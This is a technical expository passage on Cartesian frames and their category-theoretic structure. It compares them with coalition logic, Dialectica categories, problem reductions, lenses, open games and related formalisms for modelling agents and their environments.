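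*Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) derives the corrected theorem from Peleg's. If Z is the smallest set that the empty coalition can force, one can discard the outcomes outside Z, and what remains meets Peleg's requirements. Pauly's original theorem holds for finite sets of outcomes, because playable and truly playable functions are then the same. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, still gives the original theorem, which equates the functions induced by game forms with the playable ones. This equivalence holds only when the set of outcomes is finite.

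The error had little effect on coalition logic itself. Goranko and colleagues show that its valid formulas are the same whether one allows all playable functions or only the truly playable ones, so Pauly's axioms remain complete. They had to extend the language to express the difference between the two classes of functions. They also mention results linking coalition logic to alternating-time temporal logic and to the logics of "seeing to it that", which philosophers and computer scientists use to reason about what agents bring about.

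A further result shows that the counterexample does not rule out a corresponding frame. Any playable function can be made truly playable by adding a player, the "decider", who settles whatever the others leave open, without changing the powers of any non-empty coalition of the original players. In the counterexample, the original player names an infinite set S and the decider names a number n. The outcome is n if n is in S, and otherwise a default member of S. This is a frame whose agent can ensure exactly the infinite sets. No one-player game gives the agent these powers, but a Cartesian frame can because it always includes an environment, which here acts as the decider.

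### Rights, groups and morphisms

Social choice theorists use game forms and effectivity functions to study rules for many people whose preferences conflict. Moulin and Peleg looked for effectivity functions that leave some outcome stable whatever the preferences. In 1998, Peleg defined a constitution, which assigns rights to groups and specifies which sets of outcomes each group can attain by using them. A game form *represents* the constitution if it gives every group exactly those powers.

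Peleg follows Peter Gärdenfors, for whom a right is a group's ability to restrict the outcome to a certain set. Other authors identify rights with the strategies available in a game form. In a frame, a right in the first sense corresponds to an ensurable set, and a right in the second sense corresponds to a row. The two-box and three-box searchers have the same rights in the first sense but not in the second.

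A frame instead separates one agent from everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast their approach with Arrow's theorem, which concerns combining individual preferences into a group preference over the same alternatives. They start from actions, and a group's options may differ from those of its members. An effectivity function also allows this, as the example of Edwin and the judge shows, but it has to list the powers of every coalition separately. With frames, we can try to compute the group's options from those of its members, though the tensor may leave several candidates.

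Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, connects the two traditions. He distinguishes three levels of detail. An effectivity function specifies who can do what, a game form also specifies how, and a game tree also specifies when. Garrabrant tries to recover parts of the game tree from the game form, whereas deriving an effectivity function from a game form discards the information about how.

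Vannucci represents all three as Chu spaces over {0, 1}, but his encoding differs from Garrabrant's. For a game form, each row is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and each column is an outcome. The entry is 1 if the combination leads to the outcome. The two-box search becomes a matrix with four rows, each containing a single 1.

Vannucci's morphisms can relate game forms with different outcomes, but they map whole combinations of strategies to one another, regardless of which player chose which strategy. Isomorphic game forms can therefore give players very different powers. For example, the two-box search is isomorphic in his category to a game in which the first player decides whether the prize is found and the second player's two strategies make no difference. This is because two combinations lead to "found" and two to "not found" in both games. But a single player can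 force an outcome only in the second game.

Vannucci states that alpha- and beta-effectivity are functors from this category to his category of effectivity functions. A functor must send isomorphic objects to isomorphic objects. In the search, three coalitions (the empty one and each player alone) can force only W, while in the other game only two can, so their alpha-effectivity functions are not isomorphic, even after renaming the coalitions and sets. The claim about alpha therefore fails for the morphisms he defines. Morphisms of frames avoid this problem because g acts only on the agent's options and h only on the environment's.

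## Why category theory was chosen

Gibbard, Moulin and Peleg studied game forms without category theory. Garrabrant's opening post also defines control and observation without it, using rows and columns. Only the fourth post, *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, redefines them using morphisms. Garrabrant and colleagues value morphisms because they relate one frame to another and can be used to define further concepts. Their use of category theory suggests other reasons: functors connect levels of description, Chu spaces already have a developed theory, and every theorem has a dual.

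### Relating one boundary to another

If no division into agent and environment is privileged, we need to know both what the possible divisions are and how they are related.

Abel and colleagues argue for the premise on separate grounds. Their main claim is that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of arbitrary commitments. These include where to draw the boundary and which causal variables to use. They argue that in some cases, one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent in the causal model and another rules it out. They say goals and adaptation also depend on the frame, so their argument would still hold if someone found a principled way to draw boundaries.

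This supports Garrabrant's starting point more than his use of category theory. Abel and colleagues leave the precise mathematics of reference frames to further research. Reference frames are useful in physics because there are rules for converting measurements from one frame to another. Without such rules, calling agency frame-dependent means little more than that observers may disagree about it. Morphisms could supply some of these rules, but no morphism can convert a description with an agent into one without, because every Cartesian frame has an agent side, even if the agent is only a bystander.

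Morphisms describe what happens when the boundary between agent and environment moves. For example, we can identify the learning program either with a whole neural network or with only its last few layers. Let X be the options of the last layers, Y those of the earlier layers, and Z those of everything else, and let f(x, y, z) be the resulting world. If the agent is the whole network, the frame D has agent options X × Y and environment options Z. If the agent is only the last layers, the frame C has agent options X and environment options Y × Z. Both frames use the same function f. Garrabrant and colleagues call C a *multiplicative subagent* of D, and apply the term to any frames equivalent to such a pair.

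Moving Y across the boundary gives a family of morphisms from C to D, one for each y in Y, with g(x) = (x, y) and h(z) = (y, z). The adjointness condition holds because both sides equal f(x, y, z).

The appendix of the 2021 paper contains an error on this point. One of its definitions makes C a subagent of D if, for every environment option e of C, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an environment option f of D with h(f) = e. Garrabrant and colleagues wrongly add that this is equivalent to having a single morphism whose backward function reaches every e. In the vote example, Jack's frame has four columns and the frame for the team of Jack and Kate has two, so no single backward function can reach all four. Reaching them takes two morphisms, one in which Kate votes for the party and one in which she votes against. The proofs in the paper use the correct version.

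Some changes of boundary have no morphism. In a comment on the fourth post, Rob Bensinger included a frame's own transpose when he tried to list every frame with a morphism to a 2 × 2 frame with four different worlds. Garrabrant replied that the transpose can ensure sets that the original cannot. The blind walker's frame is one of these 2 × 2 frames. The weather can ensure {ur, nr} and the walker cannot, while the walker can ensure {ur, us} and the weather cannot. So no morphism connects the frame and its transpose in either direction, even though exchanging agent and environment is perhaps the most obvious change of boundary. The two frames are instead related by duality, which acts on the whole category.

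Garrabrant added that infinitely many biextensional frames over the same four worlds have morphisms to the 2 × 2 frame. One can copy a row any number of times and then add columns that distinguish the copies.

### Options as arrows

A definition by arrows uses only the morphisms into and out of a frame, not the frame's options. Ensurability is the simplest case. A set S is ensurable in C = (A, E, ·) exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C, since such a morphism picks out a row that lies entirely in S.

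One can translate the whole frame in the same way. Each agent option a corresponds to exactly one morphism [a] from 1 to C, and each environment option e corresponds to exactly one morphism [e] from C to ⊥. There is exactly one morphism from 1 to ⊥ for each world, and the composite [e] ∘ [a] is the morphism for the world a · e. The evaluation map is therefore composition of morphisms.

The adjointness condition then becomes the associative law. Let m = (g, h) be a morphism from C to D = (B, F, ⋆). Composing m with [a] gives [g(a)], and composing [f] with m gives [h(f)]. The law

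[f] ∘ (m ∘ [a]) = ([f] ∘ m) ∘ [a]

says that g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f). This also explains why h runs backward. Agent options are arrows into a frame, so m carries them forward from C to D. Environment options are arrows out of a frame, so m carries them back from D to C.

The entire matrix can be recovered from the arrows, so a definition by arrows contains the same information as one by rows and columns. Any advantage must come from making proofs easier or suggesting better concepts.

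Category theory makes some proofs easier. In C & D, the environment chooses whether C or D is played. An agent can ensure a set S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to its frame. By the definition of a product, a morphism from 1_S to C & D amounts to a morphism from 1_S to C and another from 1_S to D. The agent of C & D can therefore ensure exactly the sets that the agents of C and D can each ensure.

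In C ⊕ D, the agent chooses whether to play C or D, so one would expect it to be able to ensure exactly the sets that at least one of the two original agents can. The definition of a coproduct gives morphisms from C and from D to C ⊕ D, which proves that the agent of the sum can ensure whatever either agent can. It doesn't prove the converse, because ensurability concerns morphisms into the sum and the definition describes morphisms out of it.

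For the other half, a morphism from 1_S to C ⊕ D selects either a row of C or a row of D, because 1_S has only one agent option. If it selects row a of C, the entry in column (e, f) is a · e, so a ensures S in C as long as D has at least one column f. If D has rows but no columns, D's agent can ensure every set, including S. The exception is null, which has no rows or columns. The sum of null and a one-cell frame has one row and no columns, so the sum's agent can ensure even the empty set, which neither of the original agents could.

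### A false "trivial" claim

Garrabrant originally made the corresponding claim about control, that the agent of C ⊕ D controls exactly the sets that the agent of C or the agent of D controls. Ramana Kumar refuted it in a comment, using a pair of 2 × 2 frames.

The committed walkers give an even smaller counterexample. The walker committed to carrying the umbrella can ensure {ur, us}, and the walker committed to leaving it at home can ensure {nr, ns}, but neither can ensure the complement of its set. Neither controls any set, but the agent of their sum controls both of these. The argument for ensurable sets fails here because an agent controls S when there is a morphism to its frame from 1_S ⊕ 1_T, where T is the complement of S. The frame 1_S ⊕ 1_T has two agent options, and the morphism can send one to a row of C and the other to a row of D.

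Garrabrant deleted the claim and called the mistake "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". He explained that the first versions of the theory covered only ensurable sets and that he added controllable sets much later.

DeepMind published a formalisation of the sequence in HOL, a theorem prover for higher-order logic that accepts a result only if every step follows from its rules. It would not accept the false claim about control, and it would accept the formula for ensurable sets only with the exception for null. It cannot check whether "ensurable" is a good model of what an agent can do.

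### One theorem, two proofs

An agent cannot both control and observe the same set unless its frame has no columns. Garrabrant proved this first with matrices and then with arrows, so we can compare the two methods.

The matrix proof in Garrabrant's slides uses the lemma that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. To prove the lemma, suppose some column e has a₀ · e inside S and a₁ · e outside. Because S is observable, there is an option a that has the same result as a₁ wherever a leads into S, and the same result as a₀ everywhere else. If a · e is in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions, so no such column exists.

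An agent that controls S has one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside. Any column would contain a world in S and a world outside it, which contradicts the lemma, so there are no columns.

The proof in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* uses the fact that S is observable exactly when C is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where the worlds of C₀ lie in S and those of C₁ lie outside it. If the agent can ensure S, there is a morphism from 1_S to the product. Composing it with the projection to C₁ gives a morphism from 1_S to C₁, so S is ensurable in C₁. But no world of C₁ is in S, so C₁ has no columns. If the agent can also ensure the complement of S, the same argument shows that C₀ has no columns, so the product has none either.

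The arrow proof is about as short as the matrix proof, but it depends on the equivalence of the two definitions of observability. Garrabrant's proof of that equivalence has three parts and works with individual options throughout. The arrow definition is still useful because it lets us interpret an agent that observes S as splitting into two agents, one that decides what to do in S and one that decides elsewhere.

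### Functors and borrowed theory

Functors give some results about levels of description with little extra proof. The functor p°, which replaces each world with a less detailed one, leaves morphisms unchanged. If C is a subagent of D, the same morphisms therefore show that p°(C) is a subagent of p°(D). So when the worlds record only whether the party takes place, Jack's coarse frame is still a subagent of the real team's coarse frame, even though the tensor of the coarse frames gives the wrong team.

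However, proving that p° is a functor only requires applying p to both sides of an equation. Garrabrant showed what p° fails to preserve by calculating examples, such as the vote and the machine that tests for primes.

Adopting Chu spaces also gave Garrabrant access to four decades of mathematics, some of which applies directly to agents. For example, van Benthem's theorem can be used to find a difference between the searcher and the bystander that doesn't appear in their ensurable sets. Parente lists special kinds of morphism from earlier work, including the "dense" ones introduced by Džamonja and Väänänen, and notes that one instance of a morphism defines when one logic is a sublogic of another.

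Garrabrant used little of this theory in his proofs. He shows by hand, for example, that the tensor is associative, which he calls tedious. For three frames with agent options A₀, A₁, A₂ and environment options E₀, E₁, E₂, an environment option of the combined team amounts to three functions,

g₀: A₁ × A₂ → E₀, g₁: A₀ × A₂ → E₁, g₂: A₀ × A₁ → E₂,

such that a₀ · g₀(a₁, a₂), a₁ · g₁(a₀, a₂) and a₂ · g₂(a₀, a₁) are always the same world. The three frames play the same role in this description, so it does not matter which two we combine first. The general Chu construction already implied the result. Garrabrant explains that he passed over the links to wider category theory only because his time and his familiarity with the subject were limited.

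The standard concepts also do not always fit. Category theory usually describes parts of an object using *monomorphisms*, which are arrows m such that m ∘ s = m ∘ t only if s = t. In **Set** these are the one-to-one functions. A reader suggested to Garrabrant that monomorphisms might be useful alongside his subagents, but the two notions differ. The frame ⊤ is a subagent of every frame, because the condition applies to each environment option and ⊤ has none. Yet there is no morphism from ⊤ to a frame that has environment options. (Oddly, ⊤ is a subagent of every other agent despite being at least as strong as all of them.) Garrabrant and colleagues consider subagents the most intriguing feature of the theory, and they had to develop this part themselves.

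### Two theorems for one proof

Because the category of frames is isomorphic to its opposite, every theorem about all frames has a dual that needs no separate proof. Garrabrant uses this to show that ⅋ is associative, respects biextensional equivalence and distributes over &. Each proof takes one line because he has already proved the dual statement for the tensor. The benefit is limited, since he does not expect to use ⅋ often.

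Duality is more informative about teams. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D* is a multiplicative subagent of C*. In the vote, Jack belongs to the team of Jack and Kate. The dual of this team's frame is Luke's frame, and the dual of Jack's frame is the frame for the team of Kate and Luke. So the dual statement is that Luke belongs to the team of Kate and Luke, and in both statements Kate moves from the environment to the agent.

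Ordinary subagents do not have this symmetry. The driver who knows two roads is a subagent of the driver who knows three, because the second driver could commit to ignoring the country road. The dual statement fails. It would require a morphism from the small frame to the large one that sends an old road to the country road, but the country road is worth 6 and no entry in the small frame is 6. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the multiplicative subagents are exactly the subagents for which the dual statement also holds.

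Garrabrant's slides describe ⊕ as the coproduct and 0 as the initial object, then & as the product and ⊤ as the initial object. The second "initial" should be "terminal", because ⊤ is the dual of 0.

Agent and environment can be exchanged without category theory. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* does this by swapping the set of actions with the set of observations. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that, for their purposes, self-duality means only that the transpose of a frame is a frame. Category theory adds the fact that transposing the matrices also reverses the morphisms.

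### What needs morphisms

Much of the theory can do without them:

| Part of the theory | Definition without morphisms | What morphisms contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ensurable, controllable and observable sets | conditions on rows and columns | a second definition and some shorter proofs |
| Biextensional collapse and equivalence | merge duplicates, then match rows and columns | a second definition, by homotopy |
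| Dual, ⊕ and & | explicit matrices | the proof that ⊕ is the coproduct and & the product |
| Change of worlds | replace the entries | the proof that relations between frames survive |
| Subagents | C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z | a second definition and an easy proof of transitivity |
| Strength of agents | none | the definition itself |
| ⊗, ⊸ and ⅋ | none that avoids the adjointness condition | the environment options of ⊗ and the agent options of ⊸ and ⅋ |

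The tensor of C and D is the clearest case where morphisms are necessary, because its environment options are the morphisms from C to D*. Describing these options as completed crosswords still uses morphisms, since each completed crossword is one. But defining the tensor requires only these morphisms, which are pairs of functions that satisfy the adjointness condition. The case for morphisms is therefore stronger than the case for the rest of category theory.

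In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues use matrices in the main text because decision theorists know them better, and put most of the categorical material in an appendix. They still use morphisms to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. Under the categorical definition, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥. Suppose that C₀ is a subagent of C₁, and C₁ of C₂. Any morphism from C₀ to ⊥ then passes through C₁, and its second half, from C₁ to ⊥, passes through C₂, so the original morphism does too.

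But the one result that the paper labels a theorem can be proved with matrices. The theorem is that every subagent arises in two steps: the larger agent commits to some of its options, and then part of what remains moves into the environment. If C₀ is a subagent of C₁, then C₀ ≃ C₁°(Z), where the "worlds" of Z are rows of C₁. Deleting every row of C₁ that does not appear in the matrix of Z is a commitment, and it gives a frame C₂. C₁°(Z) does not use the deleted rows, so C₀ ≃ C₂°(Z). Every row of C₂ appears in the matrix of Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂ by one of the paper's equivalent definitions.

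For commitments, the arrow definition is harder to use than the matrix one. The matrix definition says that the smaller agent has the same columns as the larger one and some of its rows, up to equivalence. The arrow definition requires a single morphism φ₀ from C to D such that every morphism from C to ⊥ is homotopic to the composite of φ₀ with some morphism from D to ⊥. Garrabrant and colleagues hope to rewrite the theory in purely categorical terms and see how far this streamlines the proofs.

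## Comparison with Dialectica categories, lenses and open games

A Chu morphism maps agent options forward and environment options back, and both routes must lead to the same world. Several other theories of interaction use a similar pair of functions with a different condition, or with none. For frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), the definitions are:

| | Forward | Backward | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
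| Chu morphism | g: A → B | h: F → E | a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f |
| Dialectica morphism | g: A → B | h: F → E | a · h(f) ≤ g(a) ⋆ f |
| Gödel's version | g: A → B | h: A × F → E | a · h(a, f) ≤ g(a) ⋆ f |
| Reduction with memory | g: A × F → B | h: F → E | a · h(f) ≤ g(a, f) ⋆ f |
| Lens | g: A → B | h: A × F → E | none |

The three inequalities need an order on W, while a lens does not involve W at all.

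### Worlds in order of preference

Valeria de Paiva developed Dialectica categories in the late 1980s. They are named after the journal *Dialectica*, where Gödel published an argument for the consistency of arithmetic that translates formulas into statements about functions. As de Paiva (2007) explains in *Dialectica and Chu Constructions*, her categories can have the same objects, products and coproducts as Chu's. A Chu morphism requires certain worlds to be equal, so the Chu construction ignores any order on W. A Dialectica morphism requires only an inequality between those worlds in a given order on W, so every Chu morphism is also a Dialectica morphism.

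The driver's worlds are numbers, so they already have an order. Suppose the highway closes on the day she discovers the country road. Her old frame C had the rows 1, 5, 7 for the seaside road and 5, 5, 5 for the highway. Her new frame R is:

| | rain | clouds | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She has lost a road worth 5 and gained one worth 6, but there is no Chu morphism from C to R. Such a morphism would have to send the highway to a row containing only 5s, and R has none. There is a Dialectica morphism from C to R, which sends the highway to the country road and leaves the seaside road and the weather as they are. The inequality holds because 5 ≤ 6. There is no Dialectica morphism from R to C, because no road in C is worth at least 6 in all weather.

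For finite frames of numbers, two values determine most such comparisons. A frame's *floor* is the best value that the agent can guarantee, and its *ceiling* is the lowest column maximum. If there is a Dialectica morphism from C to D, neither value is lower in D than in C. Conversely, if C's ceiling is no higher than D's floor, there is a morphism that sends every row of C to the row that guarantees D's floor, and every column of D to the column that sets C's ceiling. The driver's floor and ceiling are both 5 in C and both 6 in R.

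This comparison leaves out good luck. A driver who knows only the country road also has a floor and a ceiling of 6, so she is exactly as strong as a driver who knows all three roads, although the second driver can get 7 in the sun.

The inequality also changes the meaning of duality. Transposing both matrices reverses the morphism but leaves the inequality pointing the wrong way, so one must also reverse the order on W, for example by replacing each number x with −x. The dual of the driver's frame is a game in which the weather takes the agent's role and worse trips for the driver rank higher. Some orders cannot be reversed in this way, such as one with a best world but no worst one. A Chu space always has a dual, which assigns no preferences to the environment.

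De Paiva's tensor is simpler than Chu's but further from Garrabrant's idea of a team, because the members need not be in the same world. Its environment options are all pairs of functions from each agent's options to the other's environment options, whether or not the two descriptions agree on a world. If two searchers each face the two-box search, their Chu tensor has 2 columns and their Dialectica tensor has 4 × 4 = 16. An entry in the Dialectica tensor is "found" only if both searchers succeed, and one can succeed while the other fails in the same entry.

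The inequality works well for showing that one system can do whatever another does. De Paiva and two colleagues applied it to Petri nets, which model processes whose events consume and produce tokens. A morphism sends each event in the first net to an event in the second that needs no more tokens and produces no fewer, so the second net can simulate anything that happens in the first.

### Questions and answers

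If W has only the values "wrong" and "right", with wrong ≤ right, a frame can represent a problem. In *Questions and Answers*, Blass treats the columns as questions and the rows as possible answers. A Dialectica morphism from C to D is then a way to solve D using C. The function h translates a question f of D into a question h(f) of C, and g translates an answer a of C into an answer g(a) of D. If a is right for h(f), then g(a) must be right for f. Computer scientists call this a reduction of D to C.

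The search problems with two and three boxes have no Chu morphism between them in either direction, but the two-box problem reduces to the three-box one. The reduction maps each of the two locations to the location with the same number among the three, and replaces the answer "box 3", which is never right for these questions, with "box 1". Blass's *norm* of a problem is the size of the smallest set of answers that includes a right answer to every question. A morphism from C to D sends any such set for C to one for D, so D's norm cannot be larger than C's. The two-box problem has norm 2 and the three-box problem has norm 3, so there is no reduction the other way. Set theorists use the same argument with infinite norms, and Blass observes that their proofs of inequalities between certain infinite cardinals usually consist of such morphisms.

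Blass considers it more natural for g to take the original question as an input too, which gives the "reduction with memory" in the table. For example, one can find a 3-colouring of a graph by turning the graph into a logical formula and finding truth values that satisfy it. Turning these values back into a colouring may require the original graph, to tell which vertex each value describes. In Gödel's version, h gets the extra input instead, so the column it returns can depend on the agent's option.

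Either kind of extra information discards most of the matrix. In Gödel's version, there is a morphism from the two-box searcher to the bystander, because h can always put the prize in the box that the searcher does not open. Bloomfield, Jipsen and de Paiva (2026), in *Dialectica Categories over Heyting Algebras*, prove that the two-valued frames then fall into just four classes, where frames in the same class have morphisms both ways:

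- frames with no rows
- frames with rows and columns, but no row that is right everywhere
- frames with rows and columns, and a row that is right everywhere
- frames with rows but no columns.

The proof must pick a wrong column for each row in a frame of the second class. For infinite frames this requires the axiom of choice, and Bloomfield and colleagues show that the classification is equivalent to that axiom. Gödel's version therefore distinguishes ordinary frames only by whether the agent is alpha-effective for "right". By the dual argument, a reduction with memory distinguishes them only by whether the agent is beta-effective, meaning that every question has a right answer. The plain Dialectica morphism keeps more information and still separates the searcher from the bystander.

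Blass also tried alpha- and beta-effectivity as definitions of when a formula of linear logic is true. Under the simplest definition of ⅋, in which an answer is a pair and at least one half must be right, alpha-effectivity justifies the cut rule but not P ⅋ P*, while beta-effectivity justifies P ⅋ P* but not the cut rule. The two-box search frame is one of his counterexamples. He solves the problem by letting each half of the answer depend on the question put to the other half, which is why the multiplicative connectives involve pairs of functions.

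Blass adds an operation for problems in sequence. The questioner asks a question from C, hears the answer, and uses it to choose a question from D. A column is therefore a question e in E together with a function from A to F. A row is still a pair of answers, so only the questioner can adapt.

### Lenses

A *lens* is a pair of functions for looking at part of something and then updating the whole. The forward function may extract the address from a customer's record, and the backward function may put a new address into the record. The backward function takes the old record as well as the new address, so that it can preserve the customer's name. More generally, *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) defines a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) as a pair of functions g: X → Y and h: X × R → S.

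These are the same two functions as in Gödel's version of a Dialectica morphism, but the objects have no matrices and the functions don't have to satisfy a condition. In Chu(W), agents are objects and a morphism compares two of them, whereas a lens is a morphism that is itself a process, and the objects (X, S) and (Y, R) only specify what can pass in and out at each end.

Lenses compose in sequence. If a second lens (j, k) runs from (Y, R) to (Z, Q), the composite maps x forward to j(g(x)) and maps a response q back to h(x, k(g(x), q)). The forward maps run first, then the response returns through the stages in reverse order, with each stage using the state it received on the forward pass.

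This gives lenses a time order that frames lack, but it removes self-duality. Reversing a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) would require a function from R to S that can be applied before x is known, but h also takes x as input. Lenses whose h ignores x can be reversed, and these are the Chu morphisms over a single world.

### Open games

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, use lenses to build large games from small ones. An *open game* from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four parts:

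- a set Σ of strategies, or of combinations of strategies if there are several players
- a play function Σ × X → Y, which turns an observation into a move
- a coplay function Σ × X × R → S, which passes a result back to earlier players
- a best-response relation on Σ for each *context*, which consists of an observation x and a function k: Y → R that gives the result of every possible move.

The first three parts amount to one lens for each strategy. The fourth adds what the players want.

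The simplest game is a single decision, in which a strategy is a function from X to Y. If X is {rain, sun} and Y is {carry, don't carry}, there are four strategies, one for each row of the sighted walker's frame. If it rains and k gives a payoff of 3 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, the best responses are "always carry" and "carry only if it rains", since only the walker's behaviour in the rain affects the payoff. The definition of an open game includes what the walker observes, whereas Garrabrant derives it from the rows.

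Putting two decisions in parallel gives a simultaneous game. In the prisoner's dilemma of Ghani and colleagues, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Fixing the second player's move gives the first player's context. If the second cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore best for the first player either way, and by symmetry for the second. Mutual defection is the only combination that is a best response to itself, so it is the Nash equilibrium. Ghani and colleagues show that this method gives the pure Nash equilibria of every simultaneous game with finitely many players.

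The tensor of frames combines the two prisoners into one agent, whose options include joint cooperation, whereas parallel composition of open games keeps the players separate. The tensor does not represent what either prisoner wants. Ghani and colleagues note that a single agent in control of both prisoners would cooperate.

In a sequence of games, the earlier player has to predict what the later one will do. Ghani and colleagues describe someone who gives a friend money to buy champagne. That person's utility comes from the bottle the friend hands back, which the friend's coplay function determines. To evaluate each possible move y, the composite game runs the second game on y with the second player's current strategy, finds the final result, and passes it back through coplay. This gives the first player the function k, so the first game needs no other information about the second.

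Like lenses, open games have a direction, so one can exchange X and S in an object but cannot reverse a game. There is a game that takes a future value and makes it the goal of an earlier decision, but no natural game that does the opposite. Games are also harder to compare. Ghani and colleagues treat two games as equal if a bijection between their strategies preserves play, coplay and best responses. The prisoner's dilemma then equals a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers, because each has four strategies or strategy combinations, one of which is always the best response. They note that keeping the functions between strategy sets as a second layer of arrows would distinguish the two games, but they leave that approach to other work. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), later work extended open games to Bayesian games, in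 which players are uncertain about one another.

### Agents with memory and changing interfaces

*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, 2025) applies similar constructions to agents that act repeatedly in deterministic environments whose state they cannot see directly. The agent has a set M of memory states, a policy that chooses an action from the current memory, and a rule that updates the memory after each observation. Let A be the set of actions and Ω the set of observations. Since the memory determines the action, two functions, M → A and M × Ω → M, describe the agent's behaviour. Together they form a lens from (M, M) to (A, Ω).

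Wilson proves that such agents, up to differences that no environment can reveal, correspond one to one to *process functions*, a concept from the foundations of physics. A process function takes a memory state and an observation and returns a new memory state and an action. This form allows the action to depend on the observation it causes, but for every way an environment could turn actions into observations, exactly one observation must be consistent with the whole loop.

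The condition prevents the action from depending on the later observation, so time order here follows from a requirement of consistency. If observations o and o′ led to different actions, an environment could respond to the first action with o and to the second with o′, and both observations would be consistent. The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem when the agent can see into the opaque box.

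With several parties, the condition no longer forces a fixed order. In one example, three parties stand in a circle, and each receives 1 exactly when the party before it sends 1 and the party after it sends 0. No party comes first, but if each acts only on what it receives, there is always exactly one consistent result. Wilson finds a task for several agents in which policies without a fixed causal order get strictly more reward than any policy with one. He also arranges process functions into a star-autonomous category, so a theory of agents with memory can still have the kind of duality that lenses lack.

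*Polynomial functors* generalise lenses by letting the possible inputs depend on the output. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) calls the outputs positions and the inputs available at each one directions. For example, y² + y¹ has one position with two directions and another with one. It could describe a walker who either looks out of the window and sees rain or sun, or does not look and learns nothing. A map between polynomials sends positions forward and, at each position, directions back. Lenses are the maps between polynomials whose positions all have the same directions. The polynomial y² + y¹ has no single set of inputs to exchange with its set of outputs, so one cannot simply transpose it like a frame.

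*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomials to compare software agents with networks of genes that regulate one another. Its main proposition shows only that both can be interpreted in the same category, not that they have the same structure. In *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (2026), Spivak lets the interface itself change, as when an input damages a sensor and removes a channel. He represents such a system as a tree of polynomials, in which each output and input together select the next interface. He then constructs a category of these trees with a tensor and an object of maps. A frame has to include all such changes in its policies and worlds from the start.

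### Features and probabilities

Stuart Armstrong wanted to track what happens to a concept when one model of the world replaces another. His slides, *“Generalised” models*, give the example of gases, which physicists can describe with the ideal gas laws, bouncing atoms or quantum theory. In *Generalised models as a category* (Armstrong, 2021), a model consists of features such as "room temperature", a set of permitted combinations of their values, and a weight for these combinations that works like a probability. A morphism is a relation between the combinations of two models. Any set of combinations in either model must weigh no more than the set of all combinations related to it in the other.

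In February 2021, Armstrong translated frames into this setting. The features are the agent option, the environment option and the world. A triple (a, e, w) has positive weight exactly when a · e = w. A morphism (g, h) of frames becomes the relation that links (a, h(f), w) to (g(a), f, w).

Armstrong concludes that every morphism of frames comes from a morphism of generalised models. For frames with at least one row and one column, this is true only if g reaches every agent option of the second frame and h reaches every environment option of the first. When the driver discovers the country road and keeps her other two, no option in her old frame maps to the new road, so the triple (country, rain, 6) is linked to nothing. Its weight would have to be 0, but the translation requires a positive weight. Deleting a column causes the same problem. One could allow weights of 0, but the model would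 then give the driver no chance of taking the road she has just discovered.

The translation does have an advantage when the set of worlds changes. For frames, replacing detailed worlds with coarse ones is a functor between two categories. In Armstrong's category, the detailed model and the coarse one are both objects, and a single morphism links them. The weights of the detailed worlds add up to those of the coarse ones. But the condition on a relation is the same in both directions, so reversing any morphism gives another morphism. The existence of a morphism therefore cannot show that one agent is stronger than another.
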